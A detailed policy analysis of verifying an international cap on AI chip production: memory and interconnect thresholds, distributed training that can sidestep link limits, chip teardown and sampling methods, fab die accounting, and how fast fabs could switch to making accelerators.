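A cap on HBM needs a unit, and the choice makes a large difference over time. An H100 has five working stacks with 80 gigabytes in total, and a Rubin has eight with 288 gigabytes. Rubin's TPP is 140,000, compared with the H100's 15,840. If a treaty had fixed yearly production when the H100 was new, the switch to Rubin would have raised the computing power made under the cap as follows:

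| Unit of the cap | Increase in computing power |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8.8-fold |
| HBM stacks | 5.5-fold |
| Gigabytes of HBM | 2.5-fold |

A cap measured in gigabytes would be the most robust, but designers could respond by putting less memory on each chip. The memory shortage is already having a similar effect. SK hynix says some customers are moving from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones so that they can build more accelerators from the same total memory. The same dies make 50 percent more stacks that way, and each stack has as many data connections as before. A cap on the number of stacks would instead encourage taller stacks.

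HBM capacity also doesn't track computing speed closely across designs. The H20 has more HBM than the H100 but computes far more slowly. If an agreement capped only gigabytes of HBM, hardly anyone would make a chip like the H20, and designers would concentrate on chips better suited to training. Negotiators would probably need to limit TPP as well.

### HBM and packaging in China

An EUV threshold would exempt nearly all of China's accelerators, but an HBM cap would cover them, since Huawei's Ascend 910C also uses HBM. Both governments might find an HBM cap easier to accept.

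China got much of its HBM from abroad. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before US controls took effect, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). That would be enough for about 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, which need eight stacks each. But TSMC is thought to have made more than 2 million Ascend dies, which would have needed about 8 million stacks. This helps explain why HBM rather than logic now limits Huawei's production.

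CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is trying to fill the gap. It had 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4 percent a year earlier, but doesn't appear in Counterpoint Research's HBM figures. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) notes that CXMT is still building factories but faces "ongoing technical uncertainties". Huawei announced in 2025 that its next accelerators would use HBM of its own design. Chinese packaging companies can also join HBM to logic dies, though neither they nor the memory makers publish reliable capacity figures. A treaty would therefore have to begin with declarations of capacity and existing stocks, and inspectors would need to check them because a hidden stockpile of 7 million HBM stacks could undermine a cap for years.

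### HBM compared with process node

HBM does better than process node on most of the five properties that help the uranium line work.

| Property | HBM in the package | Process node |
|---|---|---|
| Physical basis | Large gap in bandwidth density | Gradual differences between nodes |
| Civilian uses fit below | Nearly all, apart from some specialised chips | No, phones use the finest nodes |
| Inspectors can tell | Yes, if they can see inside the package | They can identify the process but not the product |
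| Stable over time | Fairly, while HBM stays expensive | No, consumer chips keep moving to finer nodes |
| Crossing takes noticeable work | Yes for new plants, less for existing ones | Little, since the same fab makes both |

The physical gap between stacked memory (HBM) and conventional memory is real, but it is a poor measure of danger, because enough accelerators without HBM could still train a dangerous model. Anyone adding packaging capacity in secret would have to buy equipment that takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). An existing plant could avoid that delay by packaging capped accelerators on the lines it uses for exempt router chips.

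Process node still matters for chips like Rubin CPX and the WSE-3, which don't use HBM but need large dies from an advanced fab. Inspectors could count HBM to cover most accelerators and look for unusually large dies at the fabs to find the rest. Gaming cards also use large dies, so counting HBM would reduce the number of doubtful products but wouldn't resolve the hardest cases.

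## Whether chip-to-chip links can mark the line

Counting stacked memory doesn't settle how to classify gaming cards, but they exchange data with other chips much more slowly than accelerators do. An RTX 5090 uses its computer's ordinary expansion slot, which carries up to 128 gigabytes per second counting both directions. The H100's dedicated links carry 900 gigabytes per second, and Rubin's carry 3,600. A limit on links would have almost no effect on gamers, who rarely need more than one card.

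A limit on link speed might also separate training large models from running trained ones better than a limit on memory bandwidth would. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, while a single chip can run a small trained model on its own. If all AI work divided this neatly, a treaty could permit unlimited production of chips with slow links, which people could use to run models but not to train large ones.

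The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses link speed in two ways. It counts separate machines as one cluster if the total bandwidth between them exceeds 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. It would also let inspectors limit the bandwidth and delay between chips in monitored facilities, to allow inference while preventing training. Scher and colleagues base this on "the algorithms of 2025", which are changing. The United States used a link-speed threshold for exports in 2022 but dropped it a year later.

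### What chips send each other during training

Developers divide a training run among chips in three main ways, which they often combine.

With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups average their gradients, which are the proposed adjustments to the parameters. So each group must send about one number per parameter, however much text it has processed.

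With tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication, so they have to combine their partial results inside every layer of the model. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and represents each word fragment with 8,192 numbers. Assuming two bytes per number and four exchanges per layer, training on one passage of 4,096 fragments involves exchanging

4,096 × 80 × 4 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 21 gigabytes.

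Eight H100s running at half their peak speed could do the arithmetic for this passage in under half a second. The links between them can move the data in less than a tenth of a second, but a 25-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 7 seconds.

With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the chip with the next layers. For the same passage, neighbouring chips exchange only 67 megabytes in each direction, which takes about 0.02 seconds at 25 gigabits per second. Slow links matter less for larger models with this method, because the arithmetic grows with the square of a model's width while the data sent grows in proportion to the width.

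### Exchanging updates every 500 steps

Data parallelism over a slow link looks hopeless at first. A model with 10 billion parameters of two bytes each has 20 gigabytes to send per exchange. At 1 gigabit per second, this takes

20 × 8 / 1 = 160 seconds.

If the arithmetic for each step takes 10 seconds, chips that exchange data after every step will spend 94 percent of their time waiting. Exchanging data once every 500 steps adds an average of 0.32 seconds per step, or about 3 percent. With many sites, each may have to send up to twice as much data, but the delay is still small.

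Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that they could train language models with such long gaps. In their method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then sends the change in its parameters. The software averages these changes and updates the shared model with the average and part of the earlier updates, a technique called momentum. Each site then continues training from the updated model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that this reduced traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of performance.

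Epoch AI estimates that exchanging data at every training step over a typical home upload connection would take 5,000 years for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. By the same calculation, the exchanges would take about 13 years at the draft treaty's 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, exchanging data only once every 500 steps would take nine days.

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends different parts of the model at different times while the chips continue training, and compresses each number to 4 bits. Together, these changes reduce the required bandwidth to about a hundredth of what ordinary data parallelism uses.

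The start-up Prime Intellect used the original method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, at up to 14 sites on three continents. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged data for 7 minutes, so the chips were idle 16 percent of the time. With the data sent as 8-bit numbers, this implies a connection speed of only about 0.35 gigabits per second. Epoch AI rates the model about as capable as a conventionally trained one that used a similar amount of computation, so the slow links don't seem to have reduced its capability much.

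In Google's newest version, sites also no longer have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way with eight groups averaged 68.0 on text tests, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training. It did slightly worse on image tests, at 55.3 compared with 56.2.

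The researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups spread over four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all the groups in one place, while ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. They acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. But a treaty that limited links would create the same shortage of bandwidth.

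Douillard and colleagues estimate that ordinary training of a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one-second steps, needs 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, while their method needs 0.84. With five-second steps their method needs 0.17, so a model 100 times as large would need roughly 17, still below the treaty's threshold of 25.

Compression may not reduce this much further. In their tests, sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the model's error measure by only 0.09 percent, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated long fibre connections and found that a tiny model trained to completion needed 5 bits. A larger language model tolerated 1 bit, but only early in its training. Other researchers are trying to reduce the waiting instead. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets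 sites continue with slightly different copies of the model, and reports results that are comparable to the original method's or closely match them.

Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because most of the chips only generate attempts at tasks. They receive updated parameters and send back text, and they can use a version of the model that is a few steps old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a new version takes about 8.5 minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the model. But the company went back to a centralised system for its larger INTELLECT-3.

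### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave. It performs broadly as well as conventionally trained models of similar size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment, so its 1.1 trillion fragments required

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

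The company Macrocosmos has tried a larger model, with 100 billion parameters. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that the run used 48 A100s in five American data centres. The engineers used pipeline parallelism, splitting the model into 16 parts with three copies of each. They compressed the data passing between parts 64-fold, from 141 megabytes to 2.2. Median upload speed was 0.86 gigabits per second.

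The system trained at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place, or about 53 percent counting the pauses to combine the copies. The run lasted only two days and covered 1.1 billion fragments, so it is weak evidence of how good a finished model would be.

Gaming hardware can take part too. Pluralis, another company, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips.

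The table compares some of these runs with conventional ones.

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 separate A100s, slow links | 7 × 10^20 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites, slow links | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Groups of eight B200s, slow links between groups | 5 × 10^23 |
| Marin | 535 billion | 11 racks of 72 accelerators | 2.7 × 10^24 |
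| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | H800s in a data centre | 3 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 | Undisclosed | Large data centre | About 5 × 10^26 |

Marin is a useful comparison because its developers work in public. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the run the largest open and live one in history, and Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the planned hardware and computation. The run needs five to six times as much computation as Covenant-72B did.

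Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet in 2025 used up to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models, such as Grok 4. Grok 4 is from 2025, so the gap with today's frontier may be wider. Internet runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

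This gap mostly reflects how few chips the projects have. Prime Intellect and the participants in Covenant-72B couldn't assemble 100,000 accelerators even with perfect links, while a government or a large company could. The MIRI draft also sets its limits far below the frontier. Training Covenant-72B took nearly half of the 10^24 operations at which the draft bans training, and 48 times the amount at which it requires approval.

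### What slow links still cost

Low-communication training usually becomes less efficient as developers add sites. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces this to how the software combines the sites' updates. Douillard and colleagues found that updates from different groups point in almost unrelated directions. A plain average of 16 updates is only about a quarter as long as a single update, so the shared model moves too little. They reduced the problem by averaging length and direction separately, but 16 groups still did slightly worse than 8 in some tests.

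Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight costs as much as reducing the available computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, the penalty for n sites is

1.5^(log n / log 8).

| Sites | Computation needed, compared with one site |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 64 | 2.3 times |
| 512 | 3.4 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |

Google's results suggest that the penalty at eight sites can be much smaller than this. No one has tested thousands of sites at a useful scale, so the lower rows are speculative.

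Memory is a harder constraint. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* that low-communication methods generally still train the entire model at each site. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter itself, its gradient and the optimiser's records. A 72-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.15 terabytes, which is why each participant in Covenant-72B had to provide eight B200s, at about $50 an hour.

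The draft treaty would leave a site with up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters. But the limit is based on computing speed rather than memory, so a site with 107 of the slower H20s would also stay within it. Those chips have 10.3 terabytes, enough for about 640 billion parameters. The draft would still forbid combining several such sites for one training run, however slow their connections, but inspectors couldn't rely on link speed to find these sites.

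The chips within each site also need fast links, because they share one copy of the model. A limit on every chip's links would therefore constrain developers much more than a limit on connections between buildings. Under it, they would have to use pipeline parallelism over slow links, as Macrocosmos did, or give each site a model small enough for one chip.

### Why running models also needs fast links

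Limiting every chip's links would have been less damaging when most useful models fitted on one server. The leading open models now need at least four Rubin chips. If the chips use tensor parallelism, they exchange results about twice per layer for every new word fragment. In a model with 80 layers, they make about 160 exchanges per fragment, one after another. Each exchange carries little data, but a 20-millisecond delay on each, which is common over the internet, would add about 3.2 seconds per fragment.

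Pipeline parallelism has fewer such delays, which makes inference over the internet usable, though slow. BigScience advertises up to 6 fragments per second for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model on *Petals*, which splits the model among volunteers' computers. A single H200 could in theory produce 69 per second from the same model with 8-bit parameters.

Newer models often need more communication between chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and each fragment of text uses only a few of them. Operators spread the experts over many chips, so the chips have to send fragments back and forth in most layers. This is one reason NVIDIA connects 72 accelerators in a rack with fast links.

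Operators also use fast links to send a conversation's stored data from servers that process prompts to servers that generate answers. For Llama 3 70B, the data for a 100,000-token conversation takes up about 16 gigabytes at 8 bits per number. Sending it takes 5 seconds at 25 gigabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second it takes more than two minutes, which is a long wait for a user who has just uploaded documents.

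Negotiators could reduce the harm by allowing fast links within a rack but requiring slow ones between racks. Most inference could continue, but each rack would be a good site for DiLoCo. Each of Marin's 11 racks has more than 13 terabytes of memory, enough for a full copy of its model, which needs about 8.6 terabytes for training at 16 bytes per parameter. By Epoch AI's rule, training this way would take about 1.6 times as much computation, so a three-month run would take nearly five months. The run would use about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, more than four times the level at which the draft treaty bans training.

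### How much a link limit would slow a developer

The delay depends mainly on whether the limit applies between sites or to every chip. The table gives rough estimates of the delay for a developer with a fixed number of chips, compared with using the same chips in an ordinary data centre.

| Arrangement | Training time |
|---|---|
| About eight large sites, fast links inside each | 1 to 1.5 times as long |
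| Hundreds to thousands of small sites, fast links inside each | 3 to 6 times as long |
| Slow links between all chips | 3 to 11 times as long |

The last row combines Epoch AI's penalties for 8 to 10,000 copies of the model with Orion-100B's overall speed of about 53 percent. Orion-100B used old A100 chips, and faster chips would spend more time waiting for the same connection. But a Rubin with a 25-gigabit connection would have about 28 times the A100's total processing performance and 29 times Orion-100B's median upload speed, so the balance between processing and upload speed would be similar.

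A determined developer could also buy more chips. If a production cap exempted every chip with slow links, a developer could use any number of them. Doubling the number of chips at each of eight sites could more than offset a 1.5-fold penalty, although adding thousands of separate sites would help less.

The penalties may shrink, because AI companies have their own reasons to train across several sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest systems are outgrowing single data centres. Google DeepMind (2026) also wants to use spare chips wherever they are, including chips of different generations in one training run. The MIRI draft would restrict research on distributed training that could help developers escape monitoring, but researchers have already published the main methods.

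If better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed by a factor of three each year, a 1.5-fold slowdown would offset about four months of progress. An 11-fold slowdown would offset a little over two years, but the rule required to achieve it would also make large models much slower to use.

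## How inspectors could establish what class a chip belongs to

Whatever threshold negotiators chose, inspectors would have to show which side of it a particular chip was on. For uranium, a portable gamma-ray detector is usually enough. Uranium absorbs its own gamma rays so strongly that only those from a thin outer layer reach the detector, so in a well-filled container the reading depends on the enrichment, not the amount. Inspectors correct for the thickness of the container wall and get a result within minutes, usually accurate to about 5 percent of its value. Reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 percent would read between about 4.3 and 4.7 percent, well below the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium.

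Laboratories get a more precise figure with a mass spectrometer, which uses a magnet to deflect uranium-235 more than the heavier uranium-238. The result is accurate to roughly 0.1 percent of its value, enough to distinguish uranium enriched to 19.75 percent from uranium enriched to 20 percent, but shipping and analysis can take weeks. Neither method reveals much about how the enrichment plant works.

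Inspectors would have to combine several procedures to establish a chip's class, because no single measurement gives it. Some of these procedures expose much more information than a uranium sample does.

### Five ways to examine a chip

The earliest check uses the design file that a chip company sends to the fab. The file contains every circuit, so engineers can look for the repeated blocks that multiply matrices, count them and measure their area. This is slow without the company's documentation, because the file records the circuits' shapes but not their functions. The file also doesn't show how fast the chip will run or which blocks the company will switch off. To guard against a false file, inspectors could compare it with the masks and later with photographs of a finished die.

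Inspectors can X-ray a chip once it is in its package. X-rays pass easily through silicon but less easily through solder and copper, so the image shows the connections under each die. Inspectors can measure the dies and count the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) without damaging anything. On an H100, the dies are visible once someone removes the heatsink, but a quick count can still be wrong because only five of the package's six memory positions hold working stacks.

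Technicians can also open a package with acid, heat or grinding, which destroys the chip. They can then measure the die exactly, read any marks the designers left in the metal, and cut through a memory stack to count its layers.

A laboratory removes the metal layers one at a time, or thins the die from behind, and photographs the exposed circuits. An ordinary microscope shows the large blocks, while an electron microscope can measure the spacing of single wires, which identifies the process node regardless of the manufacturer's name for it.

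The last procedure is a speed test. The laboratory mounts the chip on a board, runs programs that multiply large matrices or move data, and times them. The test doesn't damage the chip, so the owner can still sell it.

The times and costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a laboratory that already has the equipment. The costs exclude the price of the chip.

| Procedure | Time | Cost | Trade secrets exposed |
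|---|---|---|---|
| Design file and masks | Days to weeks | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost the whole design |
| X-ray of the package | Under an hour | Hundreds of dollars | Layout of the package |
| Opening the package | A day or two | Thousands of dollars | Little beyond die sizes |
| Imaging the circuits | Weeks to months | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Arrangement of blocks, dimensions of the process |
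| Speed test | Hours | Hundreds of dollars | Little, unless it needs the maker's private software |

Inspectors would need to image each chip design thoroughly only once, so the cost would be spread over every chip made. If imaging cost $500,000 and the company made a million of the chips, that would be 50 cents a chip. Imaging also reveals little that a competitor couldn't learn by buying the chip and paying for the same work. The design file is much more sensitive, because it would help a rival copy the chip. NVIDIA would probably resist showing its design files to Chinese inspectors, and Huawei to American ones.

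### Teardowns of Huawei's chips

Commercial laboratories already do most of the work of classifying a chip without the maker's help. In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without saying who had made its processor. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and sells its findings, opened one of the phones and within about a week had identified the processor as made with SMIC's 7 nm process. In 2025 it examined the Kirin X90, a Huawei laptop processor that some press reports had described as a 5 nm chip, and found the same 7 nm process.

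TechInsights has also opened Huawei's accelerators. In October 2024 it found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, although TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. TSMC then stopped shipments to Sophgo, which had ordered the dies. A later teardown of the Ascend 910C also found TSMC dies, along with older-generation HBM from Samsung and SK hynix.

These cases show that a laboratory can identify a chip's node, manufacturer and memory source even if the company wants to keep them secret. They also show how late a teardown can come, since TSMC may have made more than 2 million Ascend dies before it stopped. Opening one chip also does not show how many others exist.

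TechInsights also didn't have to decide whether the Ascend 910B was an accelerator, since Huawei sells it as one. Gaming cards would be harder to classify, because inspectors can't determine where a product category ends from laboratory measurements. NVIDIA (2026) told investors in its August quarterly report that the French competition authority is questioning whether gaming and data-centre graphics chips are separate categories. The company thinks the inquiry could affect which export controls apply to its gaming products.

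### Laboratory tests for the H200

The closest existing equivalent to a treaty inspection is the testing required by the January 2026 rule that allowed sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must choose and test a representative sample of the batch. It must certify that total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity are all "at or below" the figures in the licence application.

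The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires exporters to declare the chip's peak power consumption and explain any change in its specifications since launch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and own no stake in any party to the sale, though it may charge a fee for the tests. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which forces the exporter to find another. China would be unlikely to accept laboratories on these terms in a treaty, so each side would probably want its own laboratory to test chips from the same batch.

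The rule does not specify how many samples to test or how to test them. The method matters because a speed test is better at proving a chip is too fast than at proving it is slow enough. Even a program that only multiplies large matrices often reaches just 70 to 80 percent of an H100's peak speed. A chip with a true TPP of 26,000 that ran at 75 percent of its peak would appear to have a TPP of 19,500, under the rule's limit of 21,000. The laboratory could instead multiply the number of active units by the clock speed, but it would usually get both figures from the maker's own software.

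Laboratories had few chips to test in the first months. The government started granting licences in February 2026, but NVIDIA had made no sales by the 24th, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July the head of the Bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). NVIDIA blames Chinese government restrictions. A limited number of chips had arrived by August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each buyer's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside mainland China.

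NVIDIA's accounts give an upper limit on testing in the first half of the year. The shipments brought in less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, or under $890 million. IAPS estimates imply a price of about $30,000 per chip, so they included fewer than 30,000 H200s.

Neither the company nor the Bureau appears to have published the laboratories' names, their sample sizes or any results. The H200 would be an easy test anyway, because it is a standard product with a TPP of 15,840, well below the limit, and NVIDIA has no reason to misstate its speed. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, would better test whether a laboratory can measure accurately enough.

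The testing requirement also serves to collect a tariff. H200s are made in Asia, so they have to enter the United States for the test, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they do. CNAS and IAPS both describe the result as a fee on exports. At $30,000 a chip, the tariff is about $7,500, which is surely far more than the test costs. NVIDIA says it has been unable to pass any of it on to customers. Treaty inspectors could avoid the tariff by testing chips near the packaging plants.

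Still, technical specifications are easier to check than most of what exporters must certify under the rule. For instance, they must certify that sales to China won't take fab capacity away from American customers. IAPS points out that the Bureau can't check this without seeing the fabs' order books and internal messages.

### Circuits that are present but switched off

A speed test measures a chip as its maker has configured it. Makers can disable part of a die permanently by breaking tiny fuses on it, or they can disable it through firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The disabled circuits remain on the die but don't contribute to the test result.

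The H20, which uses the same basic die as the H100, shows how large the difference can be. A photograph of that die would show 144 processing blocks with 4 matrix units in each, or 576 units. Each unit can do 512 multiply-accumulate computations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers. At the H100's speed of 1.83 billion cycles per second, the whole die could perform

576 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion ≈ 1,079 trillion operations per second.

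That is a TPP of about 17,300, more than seven times the H20's 2,368.

The speed test shows what a buyer can do with the chip as sold. The die analysis gives the most the silicon could do if every block worked and the maker had switched them all on. This can overstate what a given chip could ever do, because some disabled blocks are faulty, even on the H100.

When the American government dilutes highly enriched uranium to reactor grade, the product is low-enriched uranium, and reversing the process requires centrifuges. A chip slowed by broken fuses or firmware, however, still contains the hardware of the faster chip. How long a chip stays slow depends on the type of limit. The most reliable method is to leave the extra units out of the design. Breaking fuses is less reliable, but it does physically change the chip. A firmware limit lasts only as long as the maker chooses to keep it and the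 maker's government doesn't order it removed.

A production cap could therefore count every chip at the full speed of its die. An H20 would then use up 1.09 H100-equivalents of the quota, compared with 0.15 if inspectors relied on the speed test, a difference of about 940,000 H100-equivalents per million chips. Companies could no longer use the H20 to get around the cap, and if they wanted a chip to count for less, they would have to design a smaller one. The rule would be somewhat unfair to companies whose chips have many defects, because they would use up quota on circuits that don't work. For the H100 the overcount would be 9 percent, and negotiators could allow for it when they set the cap.

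### How many chips to test

Suppose a company declares a batch of 100,000 slow chips, but 1 percent of them are fast. A chip picked at random has a 99 percent chance of matching the declaration. If inspectors test n random chips, the chance that all of them match is 0.99^n. For 299 chips this is just under 5 percent, so about 300 random samples give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fast chip.

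| Share that is misdeclared | Fast chips in the batch | Samples for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10,000 | 29 |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1 percent | 100 | About 3,000 |

The number of samples needed depends little on the size of the batch, unless the batch is small. Inspectors would need about 300 samples from a million chips and about 260 from a thousand. This assumes that they choose the samples themselves and that their test never misses a fast chip. If the test missed half of the fast chips, inspectors would need twice as many samples.

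But a 1 percent share may be too much to overlook. A thousand chips as fast as the H100 would be more than 60 times what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep unmonitored. The IAEA starts from the other end, and works out how many items someone would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity of material. If D is that number, N is the number of items in total and inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of missing all the false ones, they need roughly

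N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) samples.

To find 16 fast chips among 100,000, that means

100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/16)) ≈ 17,100,

or more than one chip in six.

At that point it would be simpler to test them all. Manufacturers already test every chip before selling it, so inspectors could supervise the existing test line and keep the records, as long as they could trust the equipment. But at about $40,000 for an H100, opening 300 would destroy $12 million worth of chips. Opening five would cost $200,000 and have only a 5 percent chance of finding a problem that affected 1 percent of the chips. Inspectors would probably speed-test and X-ray many chips, and open a few to confirm that the dies match the approved design.

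No amount of sampling would find a chip that the company left out of the batch.

### Following dies through the factory

To find undeclared chips, inspectors would have to start in the fab. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways for the United States and China to check on each other, assuming that a government determined to cheat would put serious resources into it. Scher and Thiergart propose locating AI chips at some starting point, for example as they leave the fab, and monitoring them from then on. Fab inspections could involve resident inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits.

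They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites. Most of the more technical methods in their survey need years of development, but they think generous physical access can often replace better technology. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for claims about chip production. An engineer on the test line might well notice a product missing from the declarations.

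Audits of dies would resemble the IAEA's accounting for uranium. If a fab starts 1,000 wafers of H100s, with 60 positions on each, inspectors know that it will produce 60,000 dies, good and bad. If the fab reports that 44 percent of them work when 54 percent do, it has 6,000 unrecorded good dies. Inspectors could ask for the true defect rates, which fabs guard closely, or they could count every rejected die and watch the fab destroy it. The second method requires much less trust. Inspectors could also check memory, because 6,000 extra H100s would need 30,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

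In one way, chips are easier to account for than uranium. An enrichment plant handles gas, and small errors in weighing it can add up to a worrying amount over a year. Dies are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly, and makers can give each one a serial number.

Fab operators would worry about inspectors learning their methods. Centrifuge operators had the same concern, and in the early 1980s they and the IAEA worked out a compromise. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but the operators can limit the route and keep sensitive details out of view. Fab operators could similarly cover machine settings while inspectors count wafers, but the inspectors would still need to see enough of a die to match it to a declared design.

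Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any fab where inspectors couldn't track the chips, as the MIRI draft would. They consider secret production of frontier AI chips infeasible today because the fabs are too large and complex to build covertly. Secrecy would be easier if the threshold fell to cover slower chips, which a small, simple fab could make. Smaller thefts of chips in transit would also matter then. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret data centres to become a problem before secret fabs do, and they suggest tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips.

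## How quickly a fab could switch to capped accelerators

A government could break a production cap without a secret fab by ordering an existing one to make accelerators instead of phone chips. The time from that order to the first finished accelerators is the closest chip equivalent of breakout time for uranium. It could be a few months or several years, depending on whether the government has an accelerator design and whether that design suits the process the fab already runs.

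Suppose a fab makes phone chips on 10,000 wafers a month with a 5 nm-class process. Each wafer has room for about 640 phone chips of 100 square millimetres each, or about 63 accelerator dies of 800 square millimetres each. Before losses, the fab could make about 6.4 million phone chips or 630,000 accelerator dies a month.

If 70 percent of the large dies were usable, some of them with faulty blocks switched off, the fab would produce 441,000 usable dies a month. A year's output would add 5.3 million H100-equivalents if the dies were used in H200s, which have the same die as the H100. That is about a quarter of the world's computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. But each die would also need memory and packaging.

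### A finished design on the same process

The switch is fastest if an accelerator design and its masks already exist for the fab's process. The H200 uses a custom version of TSMC's 5 nm process. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) explains that versions in this process family use the same core machines and differ mainly in settings such as temperature and pressure. TSMC's Arizona fab already makes Apple chips and NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators. To switch, staff would load different masks, adjust the settings and start new wafers.

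Most of the delay comes from processing, which takes 14 to 20 weeks for an advanced wafer, according to the trade publication EMSNow. Final assembly and testing can add 4 to 8 weeks, according to ECIA, an electronics industry association, so the first accelerators would be ready after 18 to 28 weeks. An experienced manufacturer may be faster, since JP Morgan estimates that TSMC takes about three months from wafer start to finished package.

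If the fab switched from phone chips to capped accelerators on 1 January, it would keep delivering phone chips until some time between early April and late May, because the wafers already in the line carry the phone chip's pattern. The first finished accelerators would appear between early May and mid-July.

NVIDIA's restart of H20 production gives some idea of how long a switch could take. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, NVIDIA cancelled orders and released its production slots, and TSMC gave the lines to other products, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H20 Production Faces Challenges* (2025). In July, Jensen Huang said restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025). NVIDIA would have had to compete with other customers for capacity, whereas a government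 could order a fab on its territory to put accelerators first.

H200 production restarted more quickly. Huang announced in January 2026 that it was under way, and NVIDIA had about 250,000 new chips by early March. IFP thinks the increase probably began in December. Even three months is short, so NVIDIA may have had some unfinished wafers or spare dies.

### A new design on the same process

A government without a suitable design would have to wait much longer. TSMC's customers need one to two years to complete a new product design, according to the *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). A mask shop then has to make about 81 masks for a 5 nm design, according to SemiAnalysis. If each mask takes 10 hours to write, one machine would need 34 days for the full set. Several machines could share the work, but the shop also has to inspect and repair the masks, so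 one to two months is a reasonable guess.

The first chips would come 18 to 28 weeks later. Improving yields and raising output takes around 24 weeks, according to EMSNow. Full production would therefore start about a year after the design was finished, if the first version worked.

The fab could keep making phone chips while engineers worked on the design, and inspectors at the fab would not see that work. A government could even finish the design while still obeying the cap, and would then need only five to eight months to get the first chips.

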